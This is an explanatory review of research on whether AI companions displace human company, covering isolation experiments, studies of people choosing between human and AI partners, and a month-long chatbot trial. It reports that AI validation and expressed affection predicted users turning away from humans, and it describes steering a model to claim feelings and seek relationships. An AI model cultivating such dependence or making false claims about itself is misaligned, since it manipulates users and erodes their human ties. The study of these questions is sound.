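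People who feel excluded often try to compensate, for instance by expecting to talk more with friends and family. *Products as Pals* (Mourey, Olson and Yoon, 2017) reports four experiments in which humanlike products reduced the effects of exclusion. The DePaulia, a student newspaper, gives Siri and the Roomba as examples of such products, and lists expected contact with friends and family among the reactions they weakened. This is evidence that a stand-in can weaken the urge to reconnect. But exclusion had temporarily raised that urge, and cancelling the increase is different from making people want less company than usual.

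In the experiment reported in *Social snacking with a virtual agent* (Krämer, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), 79 people interacted with an animated character on a screen. For some, the character's body language responded to what they did. Participants with a strong need to belong were less willing to take part in social activities afterwards, but only if they had met the responsive version.

This result is the closest to what people fear from AI companions, but it is fragile. It rests on a few dozen participants, because the 79 people were divided between two versions and the effect appeared only in those with a strong need to belong. The experiment compared one character with another, so it cannot show how either compares with spending the time alone. Participants also answered straight after the conversation, when any temporary satisfaction of their need for company would not yet have worn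 off.

*No Evidence for Social Surrogacy in Fostering Intentions to Follow Social Distancing*, a larger study by Sacco, Brown and colleagues, tested whether a surrogate could reduce people's wish for company during the pandemic. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, recruited American adults in July 2020 and analysed data from 534 of them. Participants played an online ball-tossing game in which two programmed players either included them or stopped throwing them the ball. They then wrote about their favourite television show, about watching whatever was on, or about a time with their best friend. Finally, they rated their wish to break social distancing, for example by going to a friend's house for dinner that night.

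Writing about a favourite show had no reliable effect overall. Excluded participants averaged 3.18 on a seven-point scale after writing about their favourite show and 2.84 after writing about whatever was on. In an exploratory analysis, excluded participants in their late forties wanted more contact after thinking about their favourite show, whereas a substitute for company would be expected to reduce that desire. Sacco and colleagues had not predicted this result, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

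The null result is also less decisive than it looks. Writing about a favourite show did not improve excluded people's mood or make them feel more accepted. If the show did not comfort them, the experiment could not test how comfort affects the search for company. Writing about a real best friend had no effect either. The wish to break distancing was also a crude measure of sociability, because it correlated much more strongly with aversion to germs (−0.56, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) than with the need to belong (0.10).

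Christoforakos and Diefenbach (2022), in *Technology as a social companion*, found a link in the other direction. In their first study, with 159 participants, those who saw a device as more humanlike were more willing to socialise. In their second, with 236, the link was clearest among people who readily see human qualities in things, provided that the device's design encouraged them to do so. Since these were correlations, sociable people may simply be more likely to see devices as humanlike.

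Gabriel and colleagues conclude from their review that surrogates supplement real relationships and do not replace them. They cite research in which parasocial bonds are associated with extraversion and empathy, and chronic loneliness does not predict them. But Petrova (2026), in *People with unfulfilled romantic needs form stronger attachments to fictional characters*, reports that people who are single or unhappy with their partners tend to have stronger romantic feelings for characters. These findings describe who forms the bonds but do not show how the bonds affect people, so a sociable viewer could still become a little less sociable by watching.

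There may be a simpler reason why television would not reduce the wish for friends. Gabriel and Schneider now propose in *The need for social embeddedness* (2024) that people watch television, follow celebrities and go to concerts partly to feel that they belong to a larger society. If so, watching a series and spending an evening with a friend satisfy different wants, and plenty of one should not reduce the desire for the other.

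None of these experiments followed participants over weeks or months to see whether they spent less time with people. The short-term evidence on seeking company is limited and mixed, and there is no evidence on lasting changes in preference.

### What carries over to an AI that answers

An AI companion shares some of the advantages of a television character. Lotun and colleagues note that parasocial figures are always available and cannot recoil from a surprising confession. The man who talks to his AI at two in the morning values it for much the same reasons. If people can draw comfort from a presenter who doesn't know they exist, it should not be surprising that they can also draw comfort from software that replies.

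Lotun and colleagues also describe the limits of one-sided figures. A film character can cheer someone up with the same joke only so many times. The character also can't notice when a viewer needs distraction more than sympathy, so a viewer on his own may sink further into a bad mood. An AI companion can tell a new joke, ask what happened and change its approach. This could make it more useful than television, and it also removes some of the reasons a person would otherwise have to go back to his friends.

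Television may take up an evening that a man would have spent with his brother, but an AI can also replace the conversation they would have had. The television research therefore probably underestimates how far an AI could displace human contact.

Television can even bring people together. Gabriel and colleagues describe a study in which people who had few friends in common with their romantic partner reported a worse relationship, but only if the couple rarely shared programmes, films or books. Time spent together did not explain the result. Couples and colleagues can talk about a series they both follow, but other people can discuss a user's private conversation with an AI only if the user tells them about it.

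### Whether "parasocial" still fits

On the usual definitions, a bond with an AI companion is not parasocial. Murray and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek out Symbolic Social Bonds?*, describe bonds with celebrities and fictional characters as one-sided bonds to "non-interacting targets". An AI companion answers a user's questions, and if it has a memory it may ask next week how things went with his brother. The user can also change the course of the conversation, which a viewer cannot do with a newsreader. Calling the bond parasocial also encourages the assumption that it will behave like fondness for a television character, when the difference between them may matter most.

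The argument for still calling a bond with an AI "parasocial" is that only the conversation is two-sided. A user may worry about upsetting the AI, but it does not worry about him, and he cannot let it down. If a two-sided relationship requires mutual concern, fluent replies are not enough. Researchers already apply the word to bonds that allow some interaction. Lotun and colleagues call viewers' bonds with YouTubers parasocial even though a YouTuber may answer a viewer's comment, and they found no difference in outcomes between YouTubers and more traditional figures such as celebrities.

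That precedent is limited because an occasional reply to a comment is very different from an hour's conversation about one's own life. The argument from concern is also weaker if perceived concern is enough to satisfy the need to belong, as Baumeister and Leary allowed.

"Interactive but not reciprocal" would describe most AI companions more accurately than "parasocial", at least for anyone who doubts that present systems care about their users. The interaction may matter more than the lack of reciprocity for predicting whether the man will still call his brother. The small experiment by Krämer and colleagues is weak evidence for this.

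## What isolation and ordinary life show about the desire for contact

If the desire for company works like hunger, people should want company more when they go without it and less once they have had some. A man whose AI companion had drawn him away from his friends would then increasingly want to see them again. Researchers have tested the comparison with hunger by leaving volunteers alone in a room for several hours.

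### Ten hours alone

*Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova, 2020) reports an experiment with 40 sociable adults aged 18 to 40. They spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. without email, social media or fiction, so they had few social surrogates. On another day they went ten hours without food, and on a third they lived as usual. After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than when they started, and on average they wanted company more.

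At the end of each day, participants looked at pictures of flowers, their favourite foods and their favourite social activities while in a brain scanner. Tomova's team focused on a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine cells, because dopamine is involved in wanting. The area within it that responds most to reward and novelty reacted more strongly to the social pictures after isolation than after fasting. People who said they craved company more tended to have stronger midbrain responses to those pictures.

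The brain results resemble hunger less closely than the paper's title suggests. The midbrain's response to social pictures was not reliably stronger after isolation than on the ordinary day. Tomova suggests that going without something may make the brain respond more selectively to that thing, but not more strongly. The participants' own reports are firmer evidence, since they said they wanted company more on the day alone than on the ordinary day. But the experiment did not test whether they would make an effort, or pay, to get it.

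*Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* reports that the desire for contact grew with each hour alone, so a few hours can make adults want company. Going without food had almost twice as large an effect on the desire for food. In Tomova's experiment, the craving for company varied more from person to person than hunger did.

### Isolation with a phone

*Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether online contact softens the effects of isolation. Forty adolescents aged 16 to 19 spent two sessions of up to four hours alone. In one session they had no contact with anyone. In the other they kept their phones and laptops and spent an average of 47% of the time in contact with people online, mostly messaging friends.

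Loneliness rose in both sessions, but less when participants had their phones (d = 0.63, compared with 1.04 without them). Boredom followed the same pattern. Messaging friends reduced the rise in loneliness but not the drop in positive mood, which was the same in both sessions.

After each session, the adolescents could earn small sums by pressing a button rapidly, and some rounds also rewarded them with pictures of people enjoying each other's company. They decided more quickly to try for the larger of these social rewards after total isolation than after the session with phones. The difference was greatest in those whose loneliness had differed most between the two sessions. If a quick decision indicates a strong desire for contact, messaging had reduced both the loneliness and some of the desire for company. An AI companion that eased loneliness might do the same, although these adolescents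 were messaging real friends. Speed is also an indirect measure. The team had planned to analyse which rounds participants chose to play, but many participants played nearly every round.

When asked directly, the adolescents reported no greater desire for contact after three hours alone than at the start, with or without a phone. This conflicts with the result in adults. Three hours may be too short to increase the desire, or the adolescents may have been used to being alone because of the social distancing rules in force at the time. They were also allowed books, and novels can substitute for social contact.

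### Social homeostasis in mice

Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps something, such as body temperature, near a set level. Some researchers propose that animals also have social homeostasis, seeking more contact when they have had too little and stopping when they have had enough.

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (*Nature*, 2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. The longer the separation, the more time the mice spent interacting when they met again. This rebound stopped growing after five days, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up.

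The team found two groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that also helps control hunger, thirst and sleep. One group was active while a mouse was alone and the other when it had company again. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation cells in mice that already had company, they sought more. Mice also avoided the place where their isolation cells had been switched on, which suggests that the activity feels unpleasant. Switching on the reunion cells made isolated mice less interested in company. These interventions show that the cells influence how much contact a mouse seeks, whereas Tomova's scans could show only that brain activity and craving were correlated.

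A surrogate for company could partly satisfy the mice. After isolated mice ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, they spent less time interacting with a companion, while running through a bare tunnel made no difference. The cloth also reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation cells recorded. The human experiments with television or animated characters give less clear evidence that a surrogate can reduce the search for company.

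The cloth probably worked because mice rely heavily on touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider rebounded as strongly as mice kept entirely alone. People evidently accept forms of company that mice do not, since messages eased the adolescents' loneliness without any touch. The mouse work supports the idea of a regulated need, but it does not show what would satisfy that need in a person, so it cannot rule out an AI that communicates by text or voice. Even among mice, the strength of the rebound varied widely between genetic strains, and one of the two strains that Liu and colleagues studied most closely showed no preference for the cloth tunnel.

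Long isolation may also have different effects from short isolation. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of animal research, reports that the behavioural effects stay much the same from an hour to a week of isolation. The effects of chronic isolation emerge after at least two weeks and then worsen. Someone who drifts away from friends over a year may resemble the chronically isolated animals more than those that rebound after a short isolation.

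### Chronic loneliness and withdrawal

The psychologist John Cacioppo described how loneliness can sustain itself. A lonely person starts watching for signs of rejection and expects to find them, so he behaves guardedly. Other people respond coolly, which confirms his fears, and he withdraws further. He may want company as much as ever but find seeking it increasingly threatening.

There is some experimental evidence for the start of this cycle. In a learning task, the adolescents gave more weight to discouraging social feedback after isolation, whether or not they had their phones during it. *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents* also reports that isolation increased learning about threats. Both results come from a few hours alone, so they show a temporary wariness that may or may not build up over months.

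The evidence that long-term loneliness reduces the desire for company is weaker. Among Tomova's 40 adults, those who had generally been lonelier before the experiment craved contact less after ten hours alone (a correlation of −0.37) and had weaker midbrain responses to social pictures. A review, *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, takes this as a sign that motivation shifts when isolation becomes chronic loneliness. Tomova is rightly more cautious. The lonelier participants also tended to respond less to pictures of food, so they may have been less responsive to rewards of every kind and become lonely as a result. The experiment also excluded very lonely people, and Tomova and colleagues cite other studies in which lonely adults responded more strongly to social rewards.

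Loneliness may dull the desire for company, or it may leave the desire intact but make people afraid to act on it. A frightened person might choose an AI because it feels safer and return to human company if people seemed less threatening, while someone whose desire had faded would have less reason to return.

### Sociability over longer periods

Extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing and sociable, is fairly stable in adults, meaning that people who are more outgoing than their peers usually still are several years later. This ranking would stay the same if everybody became a little less sociable, so its stability does not rule out a general decline in the desire for company.

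Cravings for company are less consistent than that. Across Tomova's three days, the people who craved company most on one day tended to crave it more on the others, but the average correlation was only 0.33, so a person's desire for company on a given evening depends on more than their character.

The COVID-19 restrictions cut contact for far longer than any laboratory could. They also reached nearly everyone at once, along with illness and fear of infection, so a change in sociability would be hard to attribute to isolation alone. But they let researchers test whether people who like being alone need others less. Ren (2023), in *Does dispositional preference for solitude predict better psychological outcomes*, found that people expected solitude-lovers to cope better with social distancing, for instance by being less lonely, and so gave them lower priority for help in staying connected.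 The actual difference between people with strong and weak preferences for solitude was smaller than expected in one study and negligible in another, which suggests that people who prefer being alone can still suffer when company is unavailable.

### Mistaken forecasts about talking to strangers

People can also avoid company because they misjudge what it will be like. In 2014, Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder published experiments in which Chicago commuters talked to a stranger, sat in solitude or travelled as usual. Those who talked had the most pleasant journeys, but other commuters predicted that talking would be less pleasant than solitude. According to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*, commuters also thought that only about 40% of strangers on public transport would talk to them, but everyone whom participants approached did.

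In *Hello, stranger*, Schroeder, Lyons and Epley repeated the experiment with 383 commuters on trains into and out of London. Each person predicted how the journey would feel and rated it afterwards, on a scale from −3 to 3 where 0 meant a normal journey.

| Instruction | Predicted | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit in solitude | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Travel as normal | 0.19 | 0.41 |

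Talking was again the most pleasant option. This result may slightly overstate how pleasant talking is, because 11% of those asked to talk dropped out on hearing the instruction, compared with 1% of those asked to sit alone. Unlike earlier participants, who mistakenly expected to prefer solitude, Londoners expected to enjoy talking more than the alternatives, though they underestimated how much they would enjoy it. Yet only 14% of them regularly talked to other passengers.

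An accidental change of wording may explain this. The Chicago commuters had imagined trying to have a conversation, whereas the Londoners imagined having one. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with another 148 commuters. Those who imagined succeeding predicted a score of 1.00, and those who imagined trying predicted 0.48. The wording did not affect predictions about solitude or a normal journey. So the commuters mostly expected a conversation to go well once it had begun, but the prospect of starting one with somebody who might not want to talk put them off.

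An AI companion removes that obstacle because it always answers. If the man talks to it because he assumes his brother is busy, his choice is weak evidence of whose company he would enjoy more. People hesitate to contact even those they already know. In one experiment in *People are surprisingly hesitant to reach out to old friends*, just over a third of participants contacted an old friend when given the chance, and encouraging them did not make them more likely to do so.

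Bad forecasts are only part of the explanation. *Expectations and experiences of screen time, social interaction, and solitude* (Leckfor, Wood and colleagues, 2023) asked 314 people on a university campus to imagine talking to a stranger, using their phone and sitting alone. They expected to enjoy the conversation most and ranked it first. In a later study, 107 participants talked to a stranger, texted, browsed social media, watched television and sat alone. Their positive feelings averaged 58 out of 100 after the conversation and 48 after texting, yet they ranked conversation below both texting and television. They ranked the activities after trying them, so a wrong prediction cannot easily account for the ranking. They may have wanted something less demanding, or cared about more than their mood.

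When people avoid talking to others because they expect it to go badly, experience can correct that expectation, though perhaps not for long. The Londoners assigned to talk rated their chance of talking to someone the next day at 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 0.58 for those who had travelled as normal. In *Fleeting Generalization*, Atir and Epley (2026) report three experiments that followed people over time, in which one conversation made people more optimistic about the next, especially with the same person. They argue that people remain too pessimistic because this change is unstable. Repetition may help. PsyPost's *Psychology researchers find that a simple talking to strangers intervention is surprisingly* (2022) describes a study in which repeated conversations with strangers reduced students' fears and made their predictions more accurate.

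### A need that rebounds and habits that drift

These findings support distinguishing the need for contact from the habits, expectations and skills through which people meet it. The need seems stable in the short term. Adults generally want company after a day without it, and people who like solitude did not fare much better than others when contact was limited during the pandemic. Expectations change more easily, since a single conversation can raise them and the effect can then fade. Habits and social skills could also change, though these studies did not measure them directly.

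If the man's expectations have changed but his social skills haven't, he will rarely arrange to see his friends but will enjoy the evening when one of them visits. He would say in a survey that he prefers the AI, though a few good evenings might change his answer. If his social skills have also weakened, those evenings may be awkward until he has had some practice.

Even if the man's need for company is intact, he may not return to his friends, because the rebound depends on feeling deprived. The phones eased the adolescents' loneliness and seemed to weaken their pursuit of social rewards, and the cloth tunnel reduced the rebound in mice. If an AI companion eases his loneliness every evening, he may never want company enough to overcome his reluctance to ring his brother.

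## Experiments on choosing between a person and an AI

Besides easing the man's loneliness, the AI could influence whom he turns to next. If he tells it about a bad day and the conversation goes well, he may choose it again after the next bad day, even when his brother is free. This would be path dependence, in which experience with a partner, even one he didn't choose, makes him more likely to choose that partner later. Shi and colleagues tested for it by asking people whether they wanted a human or an AI partner, assigning one regardless of their answer, and then asking again.

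### Why most participants first chose the AI

In the team's three short studies, participants chose whether to tell an AI or another participant about a recent emotional experience. In the first study, 75.5% chose the AI, compared with 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third.

Participants also used seven-point scales to rate what they expected from each partner. On average, they expected a human to be more emotionally supportive than the AI, by 0.79 points, but also more judgmental, by 1.32 points. These two expectations predicted their choice better than their expectations about advice or confidentiality did.

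People who chose the AI expected almost as much support from it as from a human, and thought a human would judge them far more. People who chose a human expected much more support from a human than from an AI, and no more judgement. Those who chose the AI also expected better advice and more privacy from it, but they seem to have chosen it mainly to avoid a stranger's judgement. If fear of judgement counts as a drawback of human company, many of them may not have preferred the AI's company for its own sake.

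### Getting the partner one did not ask for

In the second and third studies, participants then talked for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner, either a human or an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in the second study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third. The human partner was another participant acting as a listener, with the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. The analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience, 529 with an AI and 415 with a human.

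Only people who had asked for the AI clearly rated it above a human. Among them, satisfaction averaged 1.22 points higher with the AI than with a human on a seven-point scale. People who had wanted a human but got the AI found it about as empathetic and enjoyable as others found a human, but were somewhat more satisfied. Those who talked to a human gave similar ratings whether or not they had asked for one.

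Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the AI's messages for empathy, and the scores were the same for users who had wanted an AI and users who had not. So differences in the messages' empathy don't explain why users' ratings of the AI depended on their first choice. But this doesn't show that getting one's choice improves a conversation, because researchers can't randomly assign people to want an AI, and those who ask for one may enjoy talking to it more anyway.

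The human listeners also averaged only about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. Fifteen words may be enough from a friend who knows everyone involved, but a stranger can offer little beyond the message itself.

### What people chose next

Of the people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% then chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This gap appeared both among people who had first wanted an AI and among those who had first wanted a human. However, participants' first choices, which can be worked out from the size of each group, suggest an explanation other than the AI drawing people away from humans.

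| Partner they talked to | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human and then became more willing to talk to one again. This reading is tentative because the question changed. The human partner was first described as "another participant" with whom to discuss the recalled experience, and later as a "human stranger" with whom to discuss some future experience. The new wording may have shifted everyone's answers, and no group answered both questions without a conversation in between.

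The ratings support the same explanation. People who talked to a human found their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, though no more supportive. Like the London commuters who hesitated to approach a stranger, they had been too pessimistic. But these listeners were instructed to be kind, so a conversation with an ordinary stranger might correct that pessimism less.

The AI also exceeded expectations, mainly by seeming more supportive. Participants who had wanted a human rated the AI's support as highly as people who had chosen the AI had expected to rate it. Both results suggest that participants were learning what each partner was like. Such learning can change a preference, but the change should be easier to reverse than a habit, since one good conversation with a person can move the preference back toward people.

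In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues argue that path dependence is stronger for AI than for human confidants, because an AI is always available and never tired or distracted. In the experiments, a single conversation with a person had, if anything, a stronger effect than one with an AI. But availability affects how many conversations of each kind people have. A man who talks to an AI every night and rarely confides in anyone else has few chances to discover that people are less judgmental than he feared.

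The experiments had some practical flaws. If a participant assigned to a human had no match after three minutes, the software switched that person to the AI. Shi and colleagues excluded conversations that failed or barely got going, which removed about 23% of the people in the human condition and 11% in the AI condition. Dropping the worst human conversations could make people look like better partners than they were, but the results did not change substantially when the analysis included everyone who had a conversation with their assigned partner. A software error also disrupted random assignment for part of the second study, but the third study, which used a different AI, produced similar results.

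### Twenty-eight days of conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the month-long study, a trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI conducted. American adults earned $100 for talking to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of topic, and either text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. One topic group received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, another received a non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the third could talk about anything. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, so most people did little more than the study required.

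On the first and last days, participants said whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues. They could tick one or more of "a chatbot", "a human online", "a human in person" and "no preference". Shi and colleagues counted ticking either human option as choosing a human.

| Topic of conversation | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
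| Personal | 82.6% | 72.3% | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 80.5% | 75.1% | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% | 81.6% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| All participants | 82.1% | 76.5% | 25.4% | 31.9% |

By the end, the personal group was statistically significantly less likely than the non-personal group to choose a human. The open-ended group differed clearly from the non-personal group in its increase in choosing AI, but not in its decline in choosing a human.

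The non-personal group spent almost as long with the AI each day as the personal group, yet its answers hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that any regular use of an AI makes people less interested in confiding in humans, at least within a month. It doesn't rule out habit formation, because discussing history with an AI every day could build a habit of doing so without affecting who people turn to when upset.

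The open-ended group's results suggest that people's preferences may shift after only a little personal conversation. A language model classified 43.1% of the personal group's conversations as emotional support, but only 9.6% of the open-ended group's. Yet the share choosing AI rose by 9.5 percentage points in the open-ended group, close to the 11.6-point rise in the personal group. A few conversations about a real problem may be enough for someone to learn that an AI can help.

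Shi and colleagues also tested whether 13 behaviours in the conversations predicted a person's choice on the last day. After adjusting for the person's first answer and assigned conditions, they found that 12 predicted both a higher chance of choosing AI and a lower chance of choosing a human. The exception was the AI asking for personal information, which predicted neither choice. Among the AI's behaviours, validating the user's feelings was the strongest predictor of choosing AI. The odds of choosing AI roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how often the AI did this (odds ratio 1.98). Expressing affection (1.80) and empathy (1.79) came next, and empathy was also the strongest predictor of not choosing a human. Among users' behaviours, sharing problems (1.91), seeking support (1.85) and disclosing feelings (1.80) strongly predicted choosing AI.

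The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random. A user who is warming to an AI will probably tell it more about his problems, and the AI will probably respond with sympathy. The sympathy may have changed his preference, or it may have been a response to a change already under way.

The main result does not show how many people replaced a human with an AI, because participants could tick both. Someone who moved from "human, in person" to "no preference" also counts as no longer choosing a human, though they might still be happy to talk to a friend. After a month, nearly three quarters of the group that had personal conversations still chose a human.

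Every group in the trial used AI, so the overall change in the bottom row could partly reflect something else that happened during the month. This matters less when comparing topics, since a holiday or a change of season should affect all three groups. But those comparisons are only between ways of using AI, so they cannot show how preferences would have developed without it.

A more serious problem is that the groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each group, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Exclusions may have contributed to it. Shi and colleagues analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and excluded most of the others for missing daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked discussing feelings with a machine might have left the personal group sooner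 than the non-personal one. The team adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, but could not adjust for unmeasured differences. The shares choosing a human started within three percentage points of each other, so this objection applies less to the drop in that share, though attrition could still have exaggerated it.

About a third of participants used the expressive voice, which the researchers had configured to be more emotionally engaging, so Shi and colleagues are not quite right to emphasise that the shift occurred without any special emotional design. The finding also concerns stated preferences, so it does not establish that anyone confided less in friends.

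### Where repeated choices would lead

Shi and colleagues say it is hard to predict how far path dependence will go. People might still mostly prefer humans, or some might reach a point where they never do. A simple calculation can show where the rates in the short experiments would lead if they applied repeatedly.

Suppose everyone chooses a new partner after each conversation and always gets the one they choose. If p is the share choosing AI this time, the share choosing it next time is:

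next p = 0.701p + 0.455(1 − p)

The share stops changing when the next value equals the present one:

p = 0.455 / (1 − 0.701 + 0.455) ≈ 0.603

By this calculation, about 60% of participants would choose AI in the long run, whatever they chose at first. If everyone began with AI, the share choosing it would fall from 100% to 70%, then 63%, then 61%. If nobody did, it would rise from 0% to 46%, then 57%, then 59%. Since 65% of participants in the two experiments wanted an AI at the outset, this would be a slight move towards choosing a person.

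In everyday life people can't always get a human when they want one. Suppose that half of those who choose a person have to settle for an AI. The share talking to an AI each time is then p + (1 − p)/2, and the share talking to a human is (1 − p)/2. The calculation becomes:

next p = 0.701[p + (1 − p)/2] + 0.455(1 − p)/2

The share of people choosing an AI settles at about 66%. But because many who want a person don't get one, about 83% of conversations would be with an AI. A shortage of available people would therefore change what people do much more than what they prefer. Even if everyone always got an AI, the share choosing one would level off at 70.1%, so path dependence need not end with people no longer choosing each other.

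The calculation depends on several doubtful assumptions. It assumes that answers given minutes after a conversation still hold at the next choice, and that rates measured with randomly assigned partners apply to partners people have chosen. It also assumes that the human is always a stranger and that only the most recent conversation matters, so a hundred evenings with an AI have no more effect than one. If the effects accumulated, as they do in Becker and Murphy's model of habit, the share choosing AI could rise above 70%. The month-long trial can't show whether preferences were levelling off, because it measured them only at the start and end.

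The calculation also assumes that everyone responds at the same rates, but a mix of very different people could produce the same averages. Suppose 45.5% always choose AI, 29.9% always choose a human, and the remaining 24.6% stay with whichever partner they had last. Again, 70.1% would choose AI after an AI partner and 45.5% would after a human partner. In this population, nearly half would never choose a human stranger, whatever their experience. If human partners were often unavailable, those who stay with their last partner would gradually all end up with AI. Researchers would need to follow the same people through many choices to tell these possibilities apart.

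### Experiments in which people choose humans

In other experiments, people have favoured humans from the start. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four of these. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as the sudden death of their father, then took a sympathetic reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were accurate. Participants chose the human deck 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time. In the fourth, participants wrote about six situations from their own lives, knowing that they would later receive real replies to two, and chose a human for 58.4% of the situations.

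They nevertheless rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and felt more heard after reading them. The AI's lead was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when students wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 points when highly rated writers and trained crisis responders wrote them. Participants rated only replies from a source they had chosen, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that people who got an AI against their wishes would have been less impressed.

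Wenger and colleagues also tested whether people value the effort behind a sympathetic reply. Participants felt more heard when they thought the responder had tried hard, and in two of the three studies that tested this, the link was clearly stronger for human replies. But on average they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if the AI were a person. Either way, people will not automatically think a friend put more effort into a reply than an AI did, even though typing takes effort only for the friend.

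In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, using AI-written replies but attributing some of them to humans. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them, mainly when the replies expressed shared feeling or care. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies expressing only understanding scored almost the same under either label. So people seem willing to accept understanding from a machine, but they value care more when they think a person feels it.

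The same team offered people a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. An earlier version of the research, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, reports that some participants would wait up to two years, even for a person who would only read about their experience without replying. According to Nautilus, 40% were willing to wait that long, while 60% took the AI's immediate reply.

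Only the human reply involved a wait, so the 60% figure does not mean that most people preferred the AI. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, those who picked the AI mainly wanted a quick answer or were curious. The people willing to wait two years probably wanted something other than comfort, since a reply that late was unlikely to help with a recent quarrel. They may have wanted another person to know what had happened to them, which an AI cannot provide however well it writes.

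The review *AI-Generated Empathy* concludes that people still prefer human empathy, even when they rate AI empathy as better or have to wait for a human. Participants' first choices in Shi and colleagues' short studies do not fit this conclusion. The experiments differ in what they offered participants. Rival research groups do not explain the conflict, because the psychologist Amit Goldenberg worked on both Shi's studies and Rubin's.

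| Experiment | The human on offer | What the human would do | Share choosing the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, three short studies | Another participant | Talk by text | 25% to 37% |
| Wenger and colleagues, four studies | A student or other stranger | Write one reply | 57% to 62% |
| Rubin and colleagues, waiting study | A stranger | Reply, after a wait of up to two years | About 40% |
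| MIT and OpenAI trial, day 1 | Any human | Talk about personal issues | 82%, with more than one answer allowed |

The experiments in the first two rows both offered strangers, so who the human is cannot explain the difference between their results. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people more aware that they might be judged. A stranger who writes a single reply can't ask an awkward question or fall silent. Growing familiarity with AI is a less likely explanation, because Shi and colleagues found the highest share choosing AI in their earliest study, in March 2025, before Wenger's fourth study. But no experiment has changed only the form of the exchange, so it remains a reasonable guess that the possibility of being judged plays a role.

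Participants in the month-long trial could think of the human as a partner or an old friend, which probably helps explain the 82% in the last row.

*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that both university students and a national sample were more likely to intend to see a therapist if they believed that therapists give emotional support. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) records obstacles to seeing a therapist, including cost, waiting lists and the lack of help when someone needs it. One person had a good experience with a professional but found chatbots more convenient because they answered faster. Such choices depend on cost and timing, and might change if a therapist were available the same evening.

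A friend may offer more support than a stranger, but people also care more about a friend's judgement because they will see the friend again. The man might tell his brother about trouble at work and still prefer to tell the AI about an affair. Shi and colleagues accept that their results could differ if the alternative to AI were a friend, and none of these experiments offered a friend as an option. Wenger and colleagues point out that the AI was also unfamiliar to participants. People who already confide in an AI would be choosing between a friend who knows them and an AI that may have stored a year of their conversations.

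## Experiments that vary how warm or agreeable the AI is

The month-long trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did not establish whether an AI's validation makes people warm to it or is only a response to people who are already warming to it. Two other trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning the AI's behaviour. Kirk and colleagues varied how much the AI acted like a friend, and Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much it agreed with the user.

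### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues needed an AI that would stay equally warm, or equally cold, for a month. Developers usually give a chatbot a personality through written instructions, but users can undo these. In the team's tests of models instructed this way, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved the models' behaviour by about four points on a ten-point scale.

The team therefore changed the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many steps before it produces a word. Using about 10,000 prompts, the team trained one more list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations makes the replies more relationship-seeking:

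new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength and direction of the steering. At 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, replies normally. At +1 it jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences of its own and signals that it is invested in the user. At −1 the vector is subtracted, and the replies become cold and formal. Requests to change style barely affected the steered model. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the AI as steadily warmer as λ rose, with almost no loss of coherence.

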